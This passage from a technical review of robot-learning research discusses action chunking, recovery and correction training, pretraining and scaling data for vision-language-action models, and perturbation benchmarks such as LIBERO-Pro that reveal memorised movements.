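| Bag, 2 frames | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Bag, 8 frames | 85% | 70% | 55% |

The best policy with eight frames beat the best with two in both tasks, but with so few trials those gaps could easily be chance. The reversal from left to right is more convincing because it appears in both tasks and matches the simulations. Eight frames cover less than a second here, so this memory is very short, but adding frames still makes unfamiliar combinations of images more likely. Both tasks got worse again at 12 frames with two actions per image. Longer memory generally needs more demonstrations.

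### Why the two results disagree

Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the Tool Hang result, in which chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. One is that 100 runs were too few, which their data support. With 100 demonstrations of the table-leg task, even the policy that copied a memoryless expert did best with four actions per image, but with 200 or more demonstrations it no longer did.

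The other is that the Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful runs, they suggest, could make the remaining data look as though the expert had a memory. This seems much less likely. Discarding failures changes which states appear in the data, but an expert that always takes the same action in the same state still does so in the runs that remain, so the filtering can't make its action depend on the past.

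*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers a third account, which complicates both of the others. It tested a "delayed" policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an image from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks, policies that used the current image for each action succeeded 68.9% of the time. Chunking raised this to 89.2%, and the delayed policy reached 94.0%. So on these tasks the robot didn't need to commit to a sequence of actions.

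Old information can be better than new partly because the delay lets a policy reproduce pauses. An old image also comes from a time when the robot had made fewer mistakes, so it looks more like the demonstrations. If the policy can predict from that image what the expert would do a few steps later, its prediction contains less accumulated error. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in smooth systems without randomness, delay and chunks lower the worst-case error growth by the same amount.

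A fixed delay did not always match chunks. On Tool Hang, it gave 51.6% success, compared with 75.2% for chunks. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised success to 71.8%. The proposed explanation is that a network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from many different past images, and so behaves like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose individual mistakes partly cancel. In three tasks on a real arm, with 50 trials of each method, the random delay did at least as well as chunks.

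Training several networks and combining them helped further, although it multiplies the computation required. On a simulated task in which two arms pass an object between them, success rose from 12.6% to 41.5%.

These results are also some evidence against the memory explanation. If chunks helped mainly by making up for a lack of memory, they should have helped most on the tasks where the demonstrators' actions depended most on the past. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much chunks helped and how much the actions depended on the past. But Libero provides only 50 demonstrations per task, well within the range where Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error matters.

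The amount of data may therefore explain much of the dispute. With 100 demonstrations or fewer, chunks seem to reduce compounding error as well as compensate for missing memory. With several hundred demonstrations and a policy that remembers even a second of video, there is little reason to prefer long chunks on tasks like these. It is less clear how well this applies to large VLAs. Lazzati and colleagues found that at 50 to 60 commands a second, a rate at which some VLAs run, delayed single actions no longer matched chunks, though delayed groups of five actions did much better. Chunks also let real robots keep moving while the network computes, which is a separate reason to use them.

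### Teaching the robot to back up

HG-DAgger trains a policy to continue from a bad position. In RaC, the method of Hu and colleagues, a person takes over when failure looks imminent, but first returns the arms to a position that is common in the original demonstrations and only then completes the step. The run ends there because later steps would start from situations that the person had helped to create, and the policy might never reach those on its own.

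The argument for demonstrating how to back up is that it is easier to learn than the step being retried, even though a demonstration that undoes progress is bad by the usual standard. To put a shirt on a hanger, the robot has to get the hanger into the collar precisely, but it can start again from almost any position above the shirt. A policy that can reliably return to such a position gets another attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of success is 84% with two attempts and about 94% with three.

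Hu and colleagues tried RaC on a pair of real robot arms with three long tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing a container with a snap-on lid, and packing a takeaway box. For the shirt, they compared it with HG-DAgger and with collecting more full demonstrations. RaC beat both, and was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations. Its final policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours, and ByteDance's GR-3 reached about 64% with 116 hours.

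The difference between 78.3% and 75% means little, since 60 trials leave an uncertainty of roughly ten points either way. The laboratories also used different robots and shirts. But an error of that size in the success rate would not cancel out a more than tenfold reduction in data. RaC's drawback is that its successful runs took longer than those of the other methods in a simulated assembly task, because they included the retreats.

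Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often, and that the two rose together almost linearly. They compare this with language models that do better when they reason for longer. The comparison is suggestive at most, because later policies also had more training of every kind. The correlation therefore doesn't show that adding recoveries to a fixed policy would make it succeed more often.

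### Using failures as well as corrections

RaC trains on the operator's takeovers and the robot's fully successful runs. It discards what the robot did before each takeover. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence keep the bad parts too, but label them.

The RECAP method trains a second network, called a value function, to estimate from the images how many steps remain until success. If a stretch of movement brings success closer by more than a set threshold, its actions are labeled "Advantage: positive". All other actions are labeled "Advantage: negative", except human corrections, which always count as positive. The VLA trains on all of this data, with the label added to its input as text. When the robot is working, the developers always supply the positive label to prompt the VLA for the kind of action that went well before.

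They tested the resulting model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, and compared it with a version that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations but had not yet practised on the robot. On espresso and on button-up shirts, the hardest laundry test, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The practised model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods did much worse on T-shirts and shorts with the same data, so the gain did not come from the extra data alone.

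The robots could also improve without human corrections. With T-shirts and shorts, their output rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 practice runs. A narrower test started with a shirt laid out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs, again without corrections, the policy folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. Practice seems especially good at removing a specific, repeatable mistake.

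A policy that clones a recording of an arm dropping a can and then picking it up also learns to drop the can. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with two stages of training. The first cuts everything before the correction begins. The second uses whole recordings, but marks the actions that led to the error with a value of 0 and the correction with a value of 1. Runs that never recovered get a score for how far they progressed, multiplied by (1 − t/T)³, where t is the current step and T is the last one. The multiplier is an eighth halfway through a failed run, so the early actions keep some value and the last ones keep almost none. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives a value of 1, and no separate program detects failures.

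This test also gives some idea of how well ordinary policies recover unaided. The researchers cause an error, such as a shifted object or an empty gripper, confirm that it happened, and then measure whether the robot can finish the task, so a better first grasp doesn't count as a better recovery. Across simulated and real two-armed tasks, average success after these errors rose from 20% with ordinary imitation to 75% with the project's training. The same project designed both the training errors and the test errors, so the gain could be smaller for other kinds of errors. Liufu and colleagues don't claim to outperform methods such as RECAP, which they did not test side by side with their own.

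### Checking the grip and trying again

A missed grasp is one of the few failures that a robot can detect without a camera. The gripper measures the distance between its fingers. If the robot tries to grasp a can and the distance falls to nearly zero, the can isn't between them. If the fingers stop at about the width of the can, the robot is probably holding it. A simple program can check this distance and, after a miss, open the hand, back away, take a new image and try again.

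A learned policy can also use the reading directly. The table-leg policy of Zeng and colleagues, for example, received the gripper's width at every step. But a policy that receives the reading may still respond to it badly. In clean demonstrations the hand is nearly always full when it moves towards the bin, so a policy cloned from them learns little about what to do when the hand is empty. A fixed rule covers this case without new training.

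Retrying a grasp helps when failures are random, but not when the policy makes the same mistake every time. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.2% of the time. If the policy instead always grasps four objects out of five and always misses the fifth, perhaps because it is transparent, allowing three attempts still gives a success rate of only 80%. A failed attempt can also push the object to a position where it is harder to grasp.

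The width reading also can't distinguish a good grip on a slip of paper from a miss, because the paper is so thin, or the right can from the wrong one. The check has to continue while the arm is moving, since an object can fall out on the way. A planner may also trigger the retry, which brings its own problems.

### How much human work is left?

None of these methods needs someone to steer the robot once training is finished. Nearly all the labour comes before then, and the methods that use practice require a lot of it. For box assembly, each of RECAP's two rounds used 600 runs by the robot alone and 360 with an operator ready to correct it. If every run had lasted ten minutes, the time limit in the tests, the two rounds would have taken 320 robot-hours. People also had to reset the scene and judge whether each run had succeeded.

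RaC needed six rounds for the shirt, nine for the takeaway box and ten for the lid. Its budget does not count runs that the robot completed alone, although an operator had to be ready to step in during those too. Simulation can remove some of this work. Liufu and colleagues used a planner instead of a human operator to generate 6,392 recoveries in simulation, but on real robots people still set up the errors and steered the arms out of them.

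Training and deployment also aren't cleanly separated. Amin and colleagues describe their practice rounds as deployments, and a company that repeats them for each new product or site will keep paying for operators. Their finished policies made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These run times show endurance, but they can't be used to calculate how often a human had to take over.

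A robot that makes 200 picks an hour and retries a failed grasp up to twice would need help roughly 1.6 times an hour if each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success. If one object in twenty could not be grasped on any attempt, the robot would need help at least ten times an hour.

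## What does pretraining give a robot, and what does it leave out?

Corrections and retries make a robot better at jobs people have already shown it. Developers hope pretraining will help it handle what it hasn't seen, such as an unfamiliar kitchen, a thicker towel or a job nobody has demonstrated. Pretraining data comes mainly from three sources, each of which leaves out something a robot needs: images and text from the web, video of people, and recordings of robots.

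### What each source can teach

Web data can teach a robot names and meanings, but photographs don't record which joints turned or how hard the fingers pressed. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) tested how much web knowledge helps by itself. They kept a vision-language model's weights fixed and trained only a new set of weights that turned its internal activations into movement. The resulting robot scored 0% on tasks such as folding shirts.

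Video of people adds information about movement. Software can track a hand in three dimensions, and developers can then train a model to predict the hand's path much as it would predict a gripper's. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a task in which the robot recordings showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. Human video nearly doubled performance in settings like this, but only after the model had been trained on robot data from enough scenes, tasks and types of robot. The proposed reason is that varied robot data leads the network to represent hands and grippers in similar ways.

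Learning to navigate a room may require no robot data at this stage. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that the company's humanoids learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone. Navigation is probably an easier case, because the model only has to output a direction and a speed, and video of a person walking through a room shows both.

Only robot recordings contain both the commands that a particular machine received and what happened next. They are also the hardest data to get. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes remote-controlled collection as slow, costly and concentrated on a narrow range of tasks and places. Xiaomi instead had people do ordinary chores with a handheld gripper while cameras recorded, and gathered more than 100,000 hours this way. These recordings fall between human video and robot data because they give the gripper's path but nothing about the arm that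 would have to move it. A VLM then used its web knowledge to label each short clip with a description of what changed. The labeling took about two weeks.

All of these sources contain little information about contact or failure. A camera shows that fingers are touching a cup but not how hard they press, and a record of a gripper's path doesn't show the force either. People also tend to record successes, so examples of recovering from mistakes are rare.

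### Toyota's comparison with single-task policies

An impressive demo doesn't show how well the robot would have done without pretraining. Toyota Research Institute tested what pretraining adds in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, from public datasets and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. It then fine-tuned copies on single tasks and compared each copy with a policy of the same design trained from scratch on the same demonstrations of that task.

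The evaluation included 1,800 runs on real robots. For each starting arrangement, operators ran every policy in random order without knowing which policy was running, and matched the scene to an overlaid photograph before each run. Each real task had 50 runs per policy in each condition, and most simulated tasks had 200.

Three of the real-world tasks were already in the pretraining data. The fine-tuned policy was clearly better on two of them and statistically indistinguishable on the third. In simulation, it was clearly better on only 3 of 16 tasks already in the pretraining data, but on 10 of them when the team altered the scenes.

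The team also chose five long real-world tasks that were absent from the pretraining data, including slicing an apple and fitting the rotor of a bicycle brake. The pretrained policy had a clearly higher success rate than the single-task policy on two of them and completed more of the steps on four. The single-task policy never finished one task, setting a breakfast table. A pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations got further than the single-task policy trained on all of them. On five complex simulated tasks, the pretrained policy matched the single-task policy with less than 30% as much data.

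Robot pretraining seems to greatly reduce the need for task-specific data, but it didn't eliminate it. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy didn't beat the single-task policy in any of eight comparisons on real robots, and it was clearly worse in three. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have contributed to these results.

Fine-tuning also sometimes worked poorly. On a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, well below both alternatives, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. The statistics don't account for random variation in training, so retraining might change the results on individual tasks.

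Larger pretraining sets have further reduced the need for demonstrations. Xiaomi used a total of 36 hours of demonstrations to fine-tune its model on four jobs absent from its robot data, such as refilling a printer and loading a washing machine. The model succeeded in 30 of 40 runs (75%), compared with 16 of 40 (40%) for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 given the same demonstrations. Each model had only ten runs per job, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. All the models tested still did better on average with 144 hours of demonstrations.

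### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure reported a much larger effect from human data. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids do three chores there with a new model, Helix 2.5. Figure had pretrained this model on Index, its own dataset of human behaviour. For comparison, it trained a second set of policies that started from random weights. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account of the release, copies the counts from Figure's chart:

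| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | All 13–15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text rounds the lower total to 9%. The two sets of policies had the same network design, training settings and task demonstrations, and were tested in the same homes under the same rules. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that a run failed if a person had to step in for safety. Runs also had time limits, such as three minutes per towel. Figure set aside the test objects beforehand and had an AI model and then human reviewers check that none appeared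 in the task demonstrations.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", which here means only that the homes and objects were new. The company had already collected demonstrations of each chore in other places and fine-tuned a separate policy for each one. A robot with a towel-folding policy doesn't have to work out from an instruction that it should fold towels.

Neither set of policies started from a VLM, so web images can't explain the difference. This makes the test unusually clean evidence about the effect of human behaviour data. However, a network with random weights is a weak baseline for a task this hard. The test shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but it doesn't compare Index with an equal amount of robot data or with an ordinary VLM.

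All-or-nothing scoring also makes the gap look larger than the difference in skill. If each towel had an independent and equal chance of success, a 62% chance of finishing all four would mean about an 89% chance with each towel, and a 9% chance would mean about 54%. For 14 toys, the same calculation gives about 94% per toy with Index and 81% without. Failures in one home are probably related, for example because a table is slippery, but it still seems likely that a fairly moderate improvement on each object produced a sevenfold improvement in finished chores, just as small error rates build up over a long task.

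It is also unclear how new the chores were to the pretrained model. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that no tested chore made up more than 1.90% of Index. But Index grows by about 50,000 hours of recordings a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings would be over 900 hours.

### What happens as the data grows

Language-model developers rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the amount of training and the model's error. They can fit a scaling law to small training runs and use it to predict the error of a large run. Robot developers have recently begun to report similar relationships.

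*EgoScale* (2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of video filmed from people's own point of view, with the hand movements labelled as actions. It found a log-linear law, which has the form

validation loss ≈ a − b · log(hours of data)

Validation loss is the model's error on recordings outside its training data, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same amount, so each further reduction of that size takes twice as much new data as the one before.

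Figure tested one, two, four and eight times a base amount of Index data, keeping the model size and task data fixed. The error in predicting the next action fell with each doubling. A curve fitted to the three smaller sets predicted the result for the largest to within 0.54% of the total range, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园).

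Predictions like these are useful for planning, but they are about error on recordings, which can fall while a policy gets worse in use, as in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues. *EgoScale* reports that validation loss did closely track real robots' performance on the tasks it tested. A more direct approach is to measure robots' success after training on several amounts of data.

Xiaomi did this with four household jobs, such as storing shoes and packing a bag. The jobs were in the robot's later training data, but the rooms and objects were new. Every version started from the same VLM and received the same later training on robots. Only the handheld-gripper data in between changed:

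| Handheld-gripper data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first row shows the results of web pretraining and some robot data without this extra stage. That version never succeeded on the shoes, while the version with 20,000 hours succeeded 75% of the time. Xiaomi says the gains were largest on tasks with a lot of contact, which fits the idea that web data helps little with such tasks.

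Xiaomi stopped this test at about 20,000 hours because of its computing budget, so it did not measure how success changes between there and the headline figure of 100,000 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* says the results show no sign of saturation, which is fair, but each doubling of the hours helped less than the one before. The last doubling cut the failure rate by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%.

If every further doubling of the data also removed a fifth of the failures, the robot would pass 90% success at around 400,000 hours and 99% at more than 600 million. If this kind of data could be collected at Figure's rate, reaching 90% would take about a week and reaching 99% would take more than 30 years. One pair of success rates can't support a forecast, and bigger models might change the slope, since going from 5 to 10 billion parameters raised success from 75% to 79%. But the calculation shows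 how success rates can keep rising with more data while reliable work remains a long way off.

More data can also make a robot perform worse if training doesn't distinguish good demonstrations from poor ones. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) sorted Physical Intelligence's laundry demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. With ordinary training, adding the poorer demonstrations could reduce performance. When each demonstration was labeled for speed and quality, performance kept rising as data was added, because the developers could then prompt the finished model for fast, high-quality work.

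### What training on actions can erase

A VLA is supposed to combine a VLM's general knowledge with the ability to control a robot, but teaching it to move can damage that knowledge. In one test by Driess and colleagues, a VLA called π0 had to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead.

The likely cause is how π0 is trained. Training adjusts a network's weights using an error signal, called a gradient, that passes back from the output. π0's output comes from the action expert, whose weights start out random, so its early gradients carry little useful information. These gradients still flow back into the VLM and alter weights that had already learned about language and objects. Keeping the VLM fixed prevents this damage, but the version trained that way scored 0%.

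"Knowledge insulation", the remedy of Driess and colleagues, trains both parts at once and blocks the gradients between them. The total error that training minimises is

−Σ log p(next token) + α ‖ω − a − f(τa + (1 − τ)ω)‖²

The first term covers text and robot actions converted into tokens, so the VLM learns about movement in the format it already uses. The second trains the action expert, f. The expert receives a mixture of a recorded chunk of actions, a, and random noise, ω, with the proportions set by τ, a number between 0 and 1. It learns to predict ω − a, as in π0's flow matching. The expert can use the VLM's activations, but its gradients don't reach the VLM's weights. Since the two terms then train separate weights, α can be 1.

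The insulated model did better than the alternatives at putting named items in a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well. The method adds about 20% to the computation in each step, but the model learns fast enough that training takes less computation overall. Mixing web data into the training also helped, especially when the instruction named an object that was absent from the robot data.

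The advantage was less clear on a set of table-top tasks with the DROID robot, where the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. Driess and colleagues also say that instruction-following remains far from perfect, probably because of patterns in the training data. If people always clear the table in recordings of a dirty one, the model can predict the next movement from the image alone and may not learn to use the instruction, a problem that blocking gradients can't fix.

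These tests also measured only whether the robot went for the right object. They don't show how much of a VLM's ability to reason through a problem survives training to produce movements. Systems with a separate planner can avoid this problem, since the planner doesn't need that training.

### Signs of combined skills

A language model can write a recipe in the form of a legal contract even if it was never trained on one, because it was trained on many recipes and many contracts. Robots have rarely combined learned skills like this. Ai and colleagues present π0.7 as an early sign that they can.

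The model has about 5 billion parameters, and its training data includes robot demonstrations, human video, web data, and earlier robots' own runs, including the failures that many developers throw away. Each run is labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any stretch that contains a mistake. When running the model, the developers always ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. The model sometimes also receives a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture comes from a separate image model pretrained on web data, which gives web knowledge another way to guide the robot's movements.

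π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press and scoop rice into a cooker, although Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data for either job. Longer jobs needed help. Ai and colleagues say that simply asking for a cooked sweet potato would not work, so a person talked the robot through loading an air fryer, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". They then trained a planner on those instructions, and it did roughly as well as the human coach. New jobs of this kind still required new data, but the data consisted of sentences, which are much cheaper to produce than recordings of a person steering two arms.

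Another test checked whether π0.7 could transfer a skill to a different robot. Its shirt-folding data came mostly from small, light arms, and none came from the large industrial arms used in the test. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also done the task on other robots but never on this one, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, while operators on the small arms usually tilted the gripper, so it wasn't just replaying their movements. However, the comparison covers only the operators' first attempts, and they would presumably have improved with practice.

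Variety in the data seems to have mattered more than volume. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20%. On short new tasks, removing the varied data hurt performance substantially more than removing a random 20%.

The main difficulty is deciding which tasks count as new. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large for them to be certain which tasks the model has never seen. Similar kitchen appliances appeared in the human video and in outside datasets. Even with that exposure, the model succeeded around 60–80% of the time on supposedly new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, but often more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks.

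The split is clearer in RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark, because its designers control which tasks are in the official training set. Xiaomi's model succeeded on 80.2% of single-skill tasks, 57.1% of familiar combinations and only 32.1% of new combinations. That last figure is more than double the 14.9% achieved by the best earlier model in Xiaomi's comparison, but Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of data may contain chores that resemble the new combinations.

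### Is more data enough?

People who expect more data to bring general-purpose robots have a fairly strong case. Toyota, Figure and Xiaomi used different machines and data, and all found that pretraining on movement helped when the later training stayed the same. The gains extend to homes and objects new to the robots. π0.7 suggests that varied data also lets a robot combine familiar skills in new ways. On this view, 56% is an early result, and more data, larger models and more computing would reduce the remaining failures. Figure has made an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing based on this view.

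Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, are among those who think that the way language models are trained doesn't carry over to robots. There are good reasons for this view. The web already held a vast supply of text, which is what a language model has to produce, before anyone trained a large one, but no comparable archive of motor commands exists. The effect of a motor command also depends on the arm, the load and whatever the hand is touching, whereas a sentence means the same thing on any computer. And a policy that copies people doesn't necessarily learn why an action failed or what to try instead.

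极客公园 reports more specific criticisms of Helix 2.5 from two of Figure's rivals. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failed runs. Zhao's own company reports that its robot folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, but each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to finish four towels. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and said the numbers prove that imitation learning does not generalise.

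Zhao's criticism seems right and Ensslen's goes too far. A 44% failure rate in unfamiliar homes shows a failure to generalise only if the robot would have done much better in a familiar one. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as Figure's previous model and matched the success rate that model had reached at a single site where Figure had collected data beforehand. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that many of the failures came from the difficulty of the chores and not from the change of house.

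Figure cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The disagreement is about whether the same method will eventually solve it, and several measurements could help settle that question.

The most useful evidence would be the success rate on complete chores at several amounts of pretraining data. Figure has published a curve for prediction error, but it has reported chore completion only with and without Index. Testing the versions pretrained on less data in the same homes would show whether robots keep finishing more chores as prediction error falls. A steady rise from 56% towards 90% and beyond would support the case for scaling. If success levelled off while prediction error kept falling, that would be strong evidence that the training method lacks something.

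Running the same policy in familiar and unfamiliar homes would help distinguish between Zhao's complaint and Ensslen's. If the problem is generalisation, success rates should differ widely between the two settings, even as the data grows, whereas if it is reliability, they should be similar but too low in both.

Claims about combining skills need a stricter test than π0.7 has had. Developers could choose some combinations in advance, search the whole training set for similar examples, remove them and retrain the model. Its performance on those combinations should drop only slightly if it recombines skills, but much more if it relies on close matches. Retraining on a dataset of this size would be expensive, but developers could get initial evidence from smaller models.

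Another way to test whether scale is enough is to count the demonstrations a robot needs to reach a fixed, high success rate on a new job. Pretraining has already cut the hours needed to reach moderate success. If scale is enough, the hours needed to reach 99% should also fall, eventually to almost nothing. But if getting from 90% to 99% on each new job still takes about as much practice as it does now, companies will keep paying for that practice however large the pretraining set becomes.

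Another possibility, which fits neither side well, is that VLAs lack the ability to reason about failures. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that narrowly beat trained robot policies in simulation, impresses some practitioners less for its speed or stability than for its ability to try something, see the result and revise its approach. If general models like this improve faster than VLAs at controlling robots, that would suggest this reasoning is what VLAs are missing, and more recordings of successful movement would be an inefficient way to teach it.

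## What happens when the scene or the instruction differs from the training data?

A robot will encounter scenes and instructions that are not in its training data, however much data developers collect. A perturbation test measures how well it performs in such cases. Researchers take a task that a policy already does well, change one condition, and run the task again. They might move an object, dim the lights, shift the camera, reword the instruction, start the arm in a different pose, or add small errors to its actions. The drop in success rate shows how much the policy depended on that condition staying the same.

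### How a policy can pass a test from memory

The most common test of VLAs is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. Developers usually report results on four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, finds that leading models now score above 98% and differ by about two points.

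Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks repeat the training tasks, with the same instruction, objects, background and goal, and almost the same starting positions for the objects. A policy that had memorised one arm movement per task could pass without looking for the objects.

Some policies behaved as if they were repeating movements from training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its hand on air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. A policy that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn on the stove failed when told to do both in one instruction.

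The LIBERO-Pro benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The position test swaps the objects' places, and the task test changes the target or action in the instruction.

### What the LIBERO-Pro scores show

An average over all five changes can be misleading. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) shows that the public model OpenVLA averages 52% even though it never succeeds when objects swap places or the task changes. It succeeds on changes that leave the old movement correct, such as a new colour or a reworded instruction.

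The scores for changed tasks have a different problem. LIBERO-Pro's usual software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The policy can therefore receive the old instruction while the program checks for the new goal, so a robot that followed its instruction exactly would fail. Nobody has established which published scores this affects. In one independent re-test of π0.5, supplying the right instruction raised the score from 4% to 26%. That result comes from an online discussion thread, but it is a good reason to distrust near-zero scores in this column.

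Each result in the table is an average over the four groups of tasks. The table also draws on *Leap-VLA* (2026), *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) and *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Harness VLA* tested a version of π0.5 that the RLinf project had fine-tuned on LIBERO.

| Policy | Objects swap places | New target or action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, public leaderboard | 21% | 1% |
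| π0.5, re-test with the right instruction | 27% | 26% |
| Leap-VLA | 10% | 20% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 42% | 48% |
| π0.5, RLinf version | 48% | 52% |
| RageVLA, smaller version | 59% | 52% |

The best policies have improved a lot in a year, but they still fail about half the time on tasks that look almost solved in the original benchmark. Training seems to matter more than the design of the network, since π0.5 appears three times with very different results. The instruction problem can't explain the gap between 21% and 48% on swapped objects, because swapping objects doesn't change the instruction. (With a planner above it, the RLinf version averaged 82.4% over both tests.)

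RageVLA changed both the training data and the policy's input. Its software cut LIBERO's demonstrations into pieces, such as a reach or a grasp, and recorded each movement relative to the object involved. It then moved and turned the objects, adjusted the movements to match, and kept only the runs that still succeeded in simulation. This produced 132,610 training runs in which the policy could not rely on an object's usual place to find it. A separate network also gives the policy a list of the objects and their positions.

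Singh and Kanjilal then moved the target by measured distances in the Object tasks, with 200 runs at each distance:

| Target moved by | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

At 35 cm, half the runs were impossible because the target was out of the arm's reach. The π0.5 column shows that the model succeeded more than half the time when the object was 14 cm from its usual place, where an arm repeating an old path would nearly always miss. The model must therefore use the object's position to some extent rather than only replay movements, though it does so much less reliably far from the usual place.

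To test whether RageVLA was replaying movements too, the developers gave each object on its list another object's position and left the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy acts on the positions it receives. But it has only worked in simulation, where exact positions were available for training, and it recognises only LIBERO's objects. π0.5 had also trained on the original demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform after training on the rearranged ones.

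### Seventeen disturbances

LIBERO-Pro changes what the robot has to deal with at the start. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also disturbed the robot while it worked. They tested 17 disturbances on LIBERO tasks, in four groups. These are the results for π0, which held up better than the other two VLAs they compared:

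| What they disturbed | Kinds | Average success | Most damaging kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 96% | |
| Actions | 5 | 44% | Constant offset, 23% |
| Camera images | 6 | 63% | Dead pixels, 21% |
| Surroundings | 3 | 75% | Outside force, 37% |
| Instruction | 3 | 81% | Changed words, 79% |

Actions were the most fragile on average. Random errors of 2.5% of the largest allowed action cut success to 52.4%, and errors of 5% reduced it to zero. Guo and colleagues attribute this to compounding error. That is plausible, but the success rates would look similar if the hand were too unsteady to grip.

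The ranking of the four groups also depends on how strong the researchers made each disturbance. An error of five per cent of the largest movement is not equivalent in severity to one of five per cent of a pixel's brightness range. Dead pixels did more damage than any of the listed action errors. It is safer to conclude that small action errors can ruin the performance of a policy that is barely affected by new lighting (94%) or extra objects on the table (93%).

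Protecting a model against one kind of disturbance often does little to protect it against another. BYOVLA, a method that edits distracting details out of camera images, added four points on average when the images were disturbed and nothing otherwise. *VLA-Retain* (2026) reports that fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, on more camera angles raised success with a moved camera from 55.2% to 94.5%, but success from new starting poses stayed at about 25%. On *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark with seven kinds of change, changes to camera angle and starting pose lowered VLAs' performance most.

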